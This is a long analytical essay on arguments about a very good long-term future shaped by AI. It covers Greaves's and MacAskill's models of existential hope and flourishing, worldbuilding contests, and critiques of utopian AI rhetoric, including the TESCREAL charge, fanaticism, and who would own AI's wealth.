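Bostrom and Ord mostly treat the good future as something a catastrophe would take away, and the heads of AI companies use it to explain why they are building AI. Other writers think a very good future needs work of its own, because they expect a humanity that only survives to end up with much less than it could have had. The idea goes back to the 2015 report, in which Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguished people who avert threats from people who increase existential hope. The distinction matters in practice only if the two groups would do different things, which Hilary Greaves doubts they usually would, though the philosopher William MacAskill thinks they often should.

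### Greaves's model

Greaves counts an event as an existential eucatastrophe only if the gain in expected value is "comparable to or greater than" what the future was already worth. She then imagines something important that could turn out in two ways, both much better than extinction but one far better than the other. Making the better outcome more likely makes the worse one less likely, so the same action increases existential hope and reduces existential risk.

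Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 if the transition to AGI goes well, 10 if it goes badly but humanity survives, and 0 if humanity dies out.

| Chance of success beforehand | Expected value | Change if it succeeds | Change if it fails | Value of one extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 95.5 | +4.5 | −85.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 14.5 | +85.5 | −4.5 | 0.9 |

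At even odds, success is a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe. When success is 95 percent likely, it raises the expected value of the future by less than 5 percent, so only failure makes a dramatic difference. When success is 5 percent likely, it makes the expected value almost seven times as high, while failure lowers an already low expected value by less than a third.

As with Hanson's great filter, whether a good outcome from AGI would count as a eucatastrophe depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to call it one, but someone who is almost sure that AI will go well would not, because it would be roughly what she expected. The word therefore suits pessimists better than optimists, even though people now use it to sound hopeful.

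The labels also depend on the thresholds. Greaves mentions a stricter definition, on which the gain must be many times the existing value. Success at even odds then no longer qualifies, though success at 5 percent probably does. For catastrophes, she thinks a minimum loss of either 50 or 90 percent would be reasonable. With a minimum of 90 percent, none of the failures in the table is an existential catastrophe, because even a failed transition leaves a future worth 10.

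An extra percentage point of success is still worth 0.9 in every row, so a donor who can buy one has no reason to care whether it counts as hope or as risk reduction. A point may well be cheaper in one situation than in another, but that depends on the available projects.

Greaves gives another reason why one might call settling space a eucatastrophe without calling the failure to settle it a catastrophe. People naturally call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but if humanity never settles space, there is no day on which that happens. Similarly, the launch of a friendly superintelligence would have a date, whereas never building one wouldn't. But Greaves adds that an event which makes settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, so could a treaty that banned superintelligence forever, if a friendly one would have been good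 enough.

She leaves open whether people can make any plausible eucatastrophe more likely at a reasonable cost. That question is the hardest one for MacAskill too.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

If the only possible outcomes are a good one and a bad one, making the good one more likely is the same as making the bad one less likely. With three outcomes, these goals can differ. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a mediocre future 10, and a very good future 100. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the mediocre future adds 0.1 to the expected value, while moving it from the mediocre future to the very good one adds 0.9. People who can do only one of these have to choose, and the usual work on existential risk may be the less valuable option.

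*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes this argument and opens a series of essays for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. It treats the value of the future as the product of survival and flourishing. Survival is the chance that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century, whether through extinction or because worthless AI permanently takes over. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

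MacAskill's example uses figures close to his own views, with survival at 80 percent and flourishing at 10 percent:

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best feasible future

If survival became certain, the total would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If flourishing became perfect and survival stayed at 80 percent, the total would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

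MacAskill's argument holds for a fairly wide range of pessimists, though he concedes in his announcement of the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that it fails for people who think doom is very likely. By his formula, flourishing is the bigger problem whenever the chance of survival is higher than the level of flourishing. If the level of flourishing is 10 percent, someone who gives humanity a 50 percent chance of survival should still think there is nine times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival. Only someone who puts the chance of doom above 90 percent should think survival is the bigger problem.

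The figure for flourishing matters more and is much harder to defend. If it were 60 percent, making the future perfect would be worth less than three times as much as making survival certain. The two problems would then be similar in size, so the choice between them would depend almost entirely on which was easier to work on.

MacAskill adds two considerations. The first comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that a world that needed saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so its future may be worse than average, which would make saving it less valuable. The second is that people neglect the quality of the long-term future more than they neglect survival. Most people badly want to avoid dying, and MacAskill says that Americans together would pay more than a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe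 that killed everyone. Far fewer people worry about subtle moral mistakes their descendants might make in thousands of years. A commenter on the announcement answered that people often neglect their own survival too, and spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing.

The argument also depends on the impersonal view. MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival. Someone who cares mainly about her own family may want little more than a safe, healthy and prosperous century, even if that is a tiny fraction of the good the universe could contain.

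### A narrow target

Ten percent seems surprisingly low for a future without war, poverty or disease. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. These people have stopped fighting wars and restored the natural world, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future might miss most of what was possible.

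Their first argument is that serious moral mistakes are often invisible to the people who make them. Past societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and many of their members saw nothing wrong with it. People with most moral outlooks also see something terrible in the present. Environmentalists point to the destruction of nature, religious conservatives to the loss of faith, and people who care about animals to factory farming. A rich and contented society could make a comparable mistake. It might own digital minds as property even though they matter morally as much as people do, or it might give them votes and soon be run by them because they outnumber humans. It might fill the universe with blissful but passive beings when knowledge and friendship are what matter, or make the opposite mistake. Often no choice is safe under every reasonable moral view.

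Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. They also consider five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected value of the future is then about 0.03, whereas a future better than 99.9 percent of the others reaches 0.48.

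The five-factor model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. Under that assumption, the chance of reaching at least half the value of that very lucky future is about 1.5 percent. But a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be good at protecting freedom and sharing resources. If all five factors always had the same score, the chance would be about 13 percent, which is still low but nearly nine times as high. (Neither percentage is in the essay.)

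A published reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, points out that the factors never fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds. If such futures are possible, making humanity more powerful could do harm. The reply also says that if there are hundreds of factors, work on flourishing becomes astronomically more important than work on survival, however difficult it is. This is meant as a friendly amendment, but it also shows that the model can produce almost any answer, depending on the number of factors. Since nobody knows that number, the model illustrates how a future could fall short but can't be used to estimate by how much.

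### Fussy and easygoing moral views

The second argument is about moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" if many do. They find that most views they can state precisely are fussy.

On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilization that reached all the galaxies would still have to use them in close to the best way to achieve most of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect the best uses are far better than nearly all the others, much as a few experiences in a lifetime seem to count for more than the rest. In one survey they cite, over half the respondents said their most intense experience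 was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

On other views, value levels off, so a civilization can be nearly as good as possible without filling the universe. Whether this makes a very good future easier to reach depends on how one counts bad things. Suppose one happy solar system takes us halfway to the most good there could be, and one miserable solar system takes us halfway to an equally large maximum of bad. A civilization with 10²² solar systems, all happy except one, then loses half of its possible value. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable solar system hardly matters. But then adding one happy solar system to a future in which vast amounts of happiness and misery exactly cancel out could change it from no better than extinction to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe.

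These results don't show that most people's values are fussy, because the analysis includes only views that can rank every possible future and every gamble between futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. Plenty of people would say that a peaceful solar system and a peaceful galaxy are both wonderful, but have no opinion on how many times better the galaxy is.

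The essay defines value so that a future worth 10 percent of the best one is as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. So anyone who accepts MacAskill's figure should think that an 11 percent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the future we can expect if we survive. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that judging the gamble better doesn't mean anyone should choose it, since it may be wrong to take large risks on behalf of others. But a reader who finds the gamble plainly worse has a good reason to put flourishing above 10 percent, which weakens the case for working on flourishing.

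People may well hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at flight. MacAskill uses this example in the third essay of *Better Futures* (2025), then asks whether future people will aim at the right things. They might come to agree about what is good, or a minority with good values might trade with everyone else for the resources it cares about. He thinks future people probably won't hit the target without help.

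### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Since nobody knows which moral view is correct, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one.

| Plan | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Terrible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They consider three views. The first puts no limit on how good or bad the future can be, so it gives common-sense utopia almost no value compared with the best future. The second limits both, and puts common-sense utopia at 80 percent of the best. The third agrees about good futures but puts no limit on bad ones, so the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, their illustrative numbers give these results:

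| Moral view | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Someone who gives each view equal weight and averages the columns will clearly prefer the cautious plan. But averaging assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this because it implies that the unlimited view should have lost almost all its influence when astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If we adjust the scales so that no view generally has more at stake than another, the two plans score nearly the same, with the cautious one slightly ahead. If we instead match the views in pairs, wherever they seem to agree about what something is worth, the ambitious plan scores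 much higher.

The essay is right to draw only tentative conclusions from this. The calculation favors one plan or the other depending on a technical choice that hardly anyone has an opinion about, so it is a poor reason to accept a 20 percent chance of extinction. It does show that the size of the best possible future doesn't settle the question by itself, even for people who take it very seriously.

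MacAskill proposes putting off the choice of which future to aim for. He wants humanity to first reach "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, people with different moral views could live well, many futures would still be possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Ord's long reflection is one version of this. Reducing existential risk is therefore part of MacAskill's goal, which brings his view close to Greaves's objection.

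### Can anyone do it on purpose?

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. Completely solving flourishing would be worth 36 times as much as completely solving survival, but nobody can do either. On his figures, a gain of one percentage point in flourishing is worth as much as a gain of eight points in survival. If a year's work could add either one point to flourishing or ten points to survival, working on survival would be the better choice.

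MacAskill suggests stopping small groups from using AI to seize power, deciding what rights digital minds should have, and agreeing on who may claim resources in space. He also wants AI to have good values of its own and be willing to accept correction. Some of this work would also count as reducing existential risk. For example, MacAskill puts preventing concentrated power under flourishing, but a worldwide dictatorship is an existential catastrophe under the 2015 definition. The two approaches differ more clearly over digital minds and space, where a decision could lose most of the future's value without anyone noticing a disaster.

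One commenter on MacAskill's announcement thought that promoting flourishing was safer than promoting survival, because survival is good only if the future is good. Another replied that this gets complicated in practice. Giving digital minds rights might protect them from harm, but they could soon outnumber humans and take over by voting. He thought that preventing extinction often seemed to be one of the most reliable ways to help. A third said that a world full of happy digital minds would be a success even if humans lost control of it, and quoted the philosopher Peter Singer as saying he would side with happier aliens against humanity. Others found this appalling. People who disagree this much about what flourishing is may also disagree about whether a project meant to promote it would be an improvement or a catastrophe.

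The effects of today's decisions after AGI are also hard to predict. MacAskill argues that the effects of decisions made this century could last as long as extinction would, partly because AGI may give people much more control over the future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* largely accepts that the effects could last, but finds no evidence that anyone can tell whether they will be good. For example, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligent advisers could help write later. This uncertainty is a serious objection to setting detailed rules now, but a much weaker objection to keeping a dictator out of power, since a dictator could prevent any later improvement.

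MacAskill answers that work on AI safety and engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people put effort into it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether that effort had made anyone safer. The field of AI safety has grown and produced research, but AI has become much more dangerous over the same period. The example therefore shows that effort can create a field, but leaves open whether it can solve the problem.

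### Describing a future people would want

Knowing what a very good future looks like would help people aim at one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that detailed descriptions tend to put readers off. A world without serious conflict sounds dull, a world designed by one author sounds as if everyone lives the same way, and anything very different from the present feels alien. He thought these reactions came largely from the difficulty of describing utopia and didn't show that a very good future was impossible.

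Karnofsky thinks that readers undervalue the utopias they read about, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people overestimate how close such places are to the best possible future. They compare a great future to a mirage that moves away as we approach it. People think that life would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, and once they have it they notice what else is missing. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries now live in Cockaigne, the mythical land of plenty, but few people in those countries would agree. If either view is right, a reader's reaction to a described utopia is poor evidence of how good it would be.

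In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that everything has gone well, with wise government and technology close to its physical limits, and asks what people would do all day. Machines would do every job better than people could. Outside work, people would have little practical reason to exercise if a drug could keep them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brains. A robot might even look after children better than their parents did.

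Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could feel enormous pleasure and have rich experiences. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Ties to other people and to traditions would also preserve some purposes. For example, a machine can't keep someone's promise to do something in person. This is a fairly convincing reply to the worry that a solved world must be empty. But it describes kinds of value that could exist there without specifying a society, so it gives little help to someone deciding how to divide power or galaxies.

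The Cosmos Institute, which supports people who build AI for human flourishing, thinks that no theorist could specify the best future, even in principle. Its *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes saturationism, a later proposal of MacAskill's. Most versions of the view that total well-being is what matters imply that the best future might consist of trillions of copies of the same ideal life. To avoid this, MacAskill supposes that each extra life of the same kind adds less value than the one before. The Cosmos Institute agrees that variety is better than copies but thinks he gives the wrong reason. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, and that a formula based on one philosopher's intuitions leaves out this process. It also borrows Karl Popper's point that we can't know in advance what people will learn in the future.

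MacAskill already accepts much of this. He says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. Viatopia also leaves plenty of room for Mill's experiments. But the criticism counts against his numbers. A person can reasonably believe that the best future is far better than anything she can imagine, but it is much harder to see how she could know that the future we are likely to get is worth 10 percent of it rather than 1 percent or 50.

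### Building worlds

Some organizations have asked the public to describe good futures. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible and attractive worlds set in 2045. The institute, best known for warning about the dangers of AI, wanted an alternative to the mostly dystopian futures in films and novels. It hoped that detailed worlds would inspire real projects.

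The rules required a world in which AGI had existed for at least five years, an uneasy balance of power had held among the United States, the European Union and China, and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Each team wrote two short accounts of a day in someone's life and a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with two events and one statistic for every year. They also answered questions and made a picture, video or piece of music. The timeline is the most useful requirement, because a team has to explain how its world came about. But a team could assume that humanity survived AGI, although the institute worries most about whether it will.

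The contest attracted 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, and the judges chose 20 finalists. Jackson Wagner, one of the contestants, compared them in a forum post, *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding*, contrasting the "wild sci-fi" of other entries with a sober one from seven people who had studied AI governance and existential risk. The Future of Life Institute later made a podcast about the eight winning worlds, according to *FLI podcast series, "Imagine A World"*. In Core Central, a second-place world from a team that included several Cambridge researchers, politics eventually moves beyond nation states. The institute says it doesn't endorse the ideas in these worlds.

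The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, runs a programme called Existential Hope to collect positive scenarios, get more people to work towards them, and map the obstacles to them. The institute held its own contest for worlds set in 2045. The winner, Cities of Orare, features in the institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. In that world, people use AI to run prediction markets, where they bet on the effects of decisions. The use of these markets to make policy spreads across Africa and then elsewhere.

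The two institutes also made a free online course, which the podcast episode *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* introduces. Foresight required people to complete a worldbuilding course before entering its 2026 challenge, which closed on 30 June. Existential Hope offered $5,000 for the best world and $1,000 each for the best visuals, technology, institution and transformed sector, and for the most inspiring vision. Entrants could use AI tools, and every submission was to appear in an online gallery. Separately, Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* asked for a scientifically grounded meme about a positive future, because phrases such as "P(doom)" and "Black Mirror" have few hopeful equivalents.

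The numbers of teams and finalists show that people will take part in such contests, but not that any of the worlds led to a new institution or policy. Whether hopeful visions motivate people at all is a separate empirical question. The contests also have little to do with MacAskill's narrow target. A world set in 2045 is at most an early stage of a common-sense utopia, and entrants aren't trying to work out the best use of 20 billion galaxies. The contests might contribute more to viatopia, since someone who has to explain how prediction markets would govern a city may notice why that wouldn't work. For that purpose, a contest that produces dozens of incompatible worlds is better than one that produces a single world everybody likes.

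## The charge that promises of a great future mislead

Critics worry more about people with money and influence who use the promise of a great future to justify what they are doing now than about people who imagine a good 2045 for a contest. These critics say that such promises make AGI look inevitable, excuse harm to people alive today, hide the question of who will own the results, and encourage leaders to ignore warnings. Only some of them deny that AI could do a great deal of good.

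### Utopia and doom as one ideology

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction belong to one movement, although they look like opponents. Their 2024 paper groups seven outlooks common in Silicon Valley under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their followers variously hope to enhance human beings, settle space, build a superintelligence, reason better, do as much good as possible or protect the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, traces the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and says that companies use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

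*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, describes how the hope that an AGI with the right values could solve all our problems and the fear that one without them would by default mean doom both lead to the conclusion that hardly anything matters more than AGI and the people who know how to build it. Gebru and Torres note that prominent figures who warn of doom also say the possible benefits are worth the risk. A company can then call itself an AI safety organization while building the technology it warns about.

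In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres make their most practical objection, that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Engineers can test a system with a specific use because they know what it is supposed to do. Evaluators can look for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but a model that passes may still behave badly in some use nobody thought of. This objection is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, since an idea can be true even if it developed from bad ones. The history matters more if, as Gebru and Torres also claim, many people in the movement still hold discriminatory attitudes, because that would be a reason to distrust the movement's picture of a perfect world.

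*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O'Sullivan published in Noema in December 2025, explains how AGI could come to look inevitable. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. A forecast of 5 to 20 years is near enough to justify enormous investment but too distant for anyone to have to answer for it yet. Money and talent then move to AGI and away from other kinds of AI, which helps make the forecast come true. Each company also says that a rival would be less careful, so moving fast counts as the safe choice. O'Sullivan thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them.

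His point about forecasts is weaker against Amodei, whose predicted date of about 2027 is close enough to check soon. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the rhetoric. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says that stories of salvation and apocalypse together make AGI seem urgent whether or not anyone can build it. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that the promise of utopia, combined with a claim of inevitability, serves to justify immense spending.

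The best reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions an outsider would find strange, such as that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen blames people who delay it for the deaths of patients it could have saved. Republicans and Democrats would likewise look similar to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and the right to criticize rulers, yet they want different laws. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all.

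Torres writes that effective altruists and the accelerationists who want AI as fast as possible have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true, but people who share a vision of the future can still disagree about whether to build AGI now. Yudkowsky and Soares believe in both the utopia and the doom, and they conclude that today's builders should stop. The charge that this ideology makes the builders indispensable therefore fits the companies much better than the movement as a whole.

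Critics can also make AI look unstoppable. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), three groups treat AI's course as already fixed: people worried about extinction, who push for central control; accelerationists, who reject regulation; and some critical scholars, who think reform is futile. O'Sullivan mostly avoids this mistake, describing unions that have negotiated rules for workplace algorithms and indigenous organizations that govern their own data. The companies' position has also shifted since he wrote. In calling for a slowdown, Amodei conceded that people can choose the pace, and his main rivals endorsed the call. His proposal would still leave the same companies in charge.

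### Strategy or sincere belief

O'Sullivan calls the political work of these stories "very intentional". But it is hard to tell from close reading whether someone sincerely believes that AGI is coming and could save or destroy the world, or only wants investors to believe it, because both would say much the same things.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares the essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024 and finds the same structure in both. Each writer distances himself from hype and then makes huge predictions. Each presents AGI as the next step in a history that was already heading there. Both mention risks without narrowing their predictions, and both describe a future that seems to require firms like theirs but hardly mention the firms. Because competitors have good reasons to sound different, Barkett attributes the similarity at least partly to the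 position they share, and doesn't take it as evidence of bad faith.

That is plausible, but two essays by chief executives can't establish it. Showing that running an AI company produces this kind of writing would require a comparison with writing by people who promised the same future and had nothing to sell. Bostrom, for example, described a far grander future in 2003, years before anyone could invest in an AGI company. Suleyman and Bhaskar recall in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that almost nobody took AI seriously in 2010, when Suleyman founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Promising to replicate human intelligence was then an unlikely way to make easy money, so at least some people seem to have believed in this future before they could profit from it.

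People reveal more about their motives when belief and money conflict. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back while most of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit". The episode does show who had more power, but the board members were also insiders, and they risked a very valuable company over a question of honesty, which would not have happened in a purely cynical organization.

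AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's private agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This supports the critics, because the definition is about profit rather than public benefits such as curing disease. It isn't decisive, though, because a contract needs a condition that lawyers can check, and "benefits all of humanity" is too vague for that.

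The evidence so far suggests a mixture, as one would expect even if every founder were sincere. The people most likely to start an AGI company are those who think AGI is coming and that they would handle it better than anyone else, so their essays will serve their interests even if they aren't trying to. Motive therefore matters less than it first appears, because a sincere person can still be wrong, and outsiders need some way to overrule him if he is. Barkett ends up asking what institutions would allow that. The evaluators that AI companies have promised to let in could find problems, but that wouldn't give them the power to stop a launch.

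### What an enormous good could excuse

If the end is paradise, Torres asks in a passage that Brennan quotes, "what exactly is off the table" for protecting it? The argument that Torres has in mind can be written in four steps:

1. A good future would have an enormous value, V.
2. An action that raises the chance of that future by p is worth p × V.
3. The action is right if p × V is greater than the harm it does, H.
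4. If V is large enough, p × V is greater than almost any H, even when p is tiny.

The action passes whenever it raises the chance of a good future by more than the harm it does divided by the value of that future. Suppose a good future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, far fewer than Bostrom estimates. By this reasoning, killing a million people would be right if it raised the chance of that future by more than one in ten billion, and killing a billion people would require an increase of only one in ten million. Nobody can measure changes this small, so a fanatic can always claim that the killing would produce one.

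Few people who care about the distant future would defend such killings, but Torres is also concerned about neglect, which is more ordinary. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay by Torres in Current Affairs, considers whether rich people in technology take climate change lightly because they can buy their way out of it. Torres thinks a deeper reason is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

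The philosopher Peter Singer took up the warning a few months later, which surprised some readers because he is a utilitarian. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) responds to Karnofsky's suggestion that people alive now may determine whether billions of stars are ever populated. He accepts that this could be true, but fears that the idea would make every present problem seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds. He points out that Lenin and Stalin used the idea of communism as the goal of history to excuse their crimes, and that the Nazis had their "Thousand-Year Reich". Singer doesn't accuse anyone now writing about the future of favouring atrocities, but he notes that Marx didn't expect terror in his name either.

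One reader replied that this argument proves too much, because any view that ranks some problems above others is open to abuse. Someone could have told the young Singer that his concern for billions of suffering farm animals might one day justify genocide, and he would rightly have ignored it, the reader argued. The reader also said that no prominent researcher on existential risk had publicly recommended violence. That is reassuring about the researchers, but Singer's example of Marx was about followers. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* (2026) reports the arrest of a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Altman's home. Federal officials said he had a document warning of human extinction. One case is little evidence about a movement, and the fear involved was of AI rather than of losing a utopia, but it is the kind of case Singer was worried about.

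A moral side-constraint blocks the argument at step 3. Someone who accepts such a constraint thinks certain acts, such as murder, are wrong however much good they would do, and so never weighs the harm against V. Another reader objected that failing to act can also be atrocious, as when rich countries did not stop the Rwandan genocide. The usual answer is that a person may have a duty to prevent atrocities but a stricter duty not to commit one, even to prevent a worse one.

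A moral constraint against killing forbids the fanatic from killing for a great future, but it doesn't forbid neglect, since a person can ignore malaria for the sake of the distant future without killing anybody. Constraints are also harder to apply when an action only risks harm. A ban on imposing any risk of death on others would rule out driving, while allowing some risk requires a limit. Häggström's demand for majority consent before anyone builds superintelligence is one attempt to set that limit. The constraint applies at least as strongly to companies that gamble with everyone's lives for a great future as it does to people who might go too far to prevent a catastrophe.

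Brennan relies on uncertainty instead. Human reason is fallible, so a person who concludes that a genocide would save the future is much more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a genocide would save the future in one case in a million, and people wrongly conclude that it would in one case in a thousand. Someone who reaches that conclusion has only about a one in a thousand chance of being right.

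Someone who argues from expected value will reply that a one in a thousand chance is enough when V is enormous. Uncertainty stops the argument only if the action could also make the good future less likely, as a genocide surely could, by starting wars or putting murderers in power. If the action is as likely to reduce the chance of a good future as to increase it by the same amount, the two possibilities cancel and only the certain harm remains. This is a better answer than saying that tiny probabilities don't matter, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to defend. It doesn't count against ordinary work on AI safety. Brennan observes that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one in a billion chance, and people who do this work generally think that the danger is substantial and close.

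Singer proposes favoring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now and in the near future. His example is lifting people out of poverty and educating them, which he thinks is as likely to reduce the risk as almost anything else. Prindle Institute (2022) recommends the same approach as an answer to fanaticism. Readers on the forum doubted that fighting poverty reduces extinction risk as well as research aimed at it would, and they are probably right. But the rule is useful even if his example is weak. A year's delay to AGI that removed one or two percentage points of extinction risk would satisfy it, because the delay would save more people now alive, on average, than would die because of it.

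Brennan also applies the charge to Torres, who has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Premature babies and people on ventilators depend on that innovation, so Brennan argues that Torres too would ask people now alive to make large sacrifices for a better world. The comparison is fair if Torres means the proposal literally, but it doesn't make it more acceptable for others to ask for sacrifices.

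### Who would own the abundance

A forecast that AI will make the world fifty times richer does not show how that wealth will be distributed. O'Sullivan describes the present arrangement as "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose". Private companies and their investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs come, but if they don't, the public is left with much of the cost of the data centres and the industrial policy that supported them.

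An invented example shows why this matters even before anyone gets rich. Suppose a project costs 100, has a one-in-five chance of earning 400, and otherwise earns nothing. On average it loses 20, so nobody should build it. The table compares the public covering half of any loss with the public paying for half the project and owning half of it.

| | Success (20%) | Failure (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
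| Investors, when the public covers half the loss | +300 | −50 | +20 |
| The public, when it only covers losses | 0 | −50 | −40 |
| Investors, when the public owns half | +150 | −50 | −10 |
| The public, when it owns half | +150 | −50 | −10 |

In the first arrangement, investors have good reason to pursue a project that makes society poorer. Talk of abundance makes such projects easier to pursue, because it draws attention to success and away from the people who bear the losses if the project fails.

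Defenders of the promise can answer that people benefit from many things they don't own. A vaccine protects patients who hold no shares in the company that makes it. The Irish Times cites a Stanford report that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years in the countries it covered. This reply is strong for medicine, if the medicine is affordable, but weak for work. The newspaper points out that ordinary workers waited decades for a share of the industrial revolution's gains, and it expects AI to bring local pain alongside general gains. Someone who lives on her wages alone and loses her job to a machine may get little comfort from being able to use it cheaply.

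O'Sullivan proposes that the public or cooperatives own key computing resources, so that a few companies don't control them all. In the example, that would move society from the first arrangement to the second. It would also give the public a share of the income if AI replaces a lot of labour, and some say in what AI is used for. Charity can't do that, because even donors as generous as Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give away most of their wealth, still choose who receives it.

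The proposal addresses ownership better than distribution. O'Sullivan doesn't say how a public owner would divide the income, and the owner of the chips wouldn't automatically share in the profits from drugs or software that other people make with them. The public owners would presumably be the citizens of a country with data centres, so people in poor countries, which feature heavily in AI companies' promises, would own nothing. Barkett similarly complains that in the 2024 essays the world's poor appear as beneficiaries with no part in deciding what the future should be.

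Public ownership might also make regulation worse. A government that depends on AI for revenue has a reason to keep a dangerous model running, just as a company does. O'Sullivan's other suggestions would help with this, especially requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system. If a country adopted only public ownership, its government could become more reckless even as the public got richer.

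### Looking away from danger

Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, accuses people like himself of being too hopeful. In *The Coming Wave*, he and Michael Bhaskar define pessimism aversion as the tendency, particularly among elites, to ignore, play down or reject stories they see as too negative. In a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs describe it as motivated reasoning that gives the benefits more attention than the risks.

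Suleyman's evidence comes from two meetings. A few years after founding DeepMind, he told a dozen leading technology executives that AI might destroy privacy, create new cyberweapons and put huge numbers of people out of work. His last slide showed the townspeople of *The Simpsons* with clubs and torches. The executives stared at him blankly, then said that AI would create new jobs and that people had always found solutions. Some years later, at a university seminar, a professor argued that because machines for making DNA had become cheap, one person could probably kill a billion people. The audience protested that there must be some way to control this. Then they went to dinner and chatted as usual, and Suleyman admits that he joined in.

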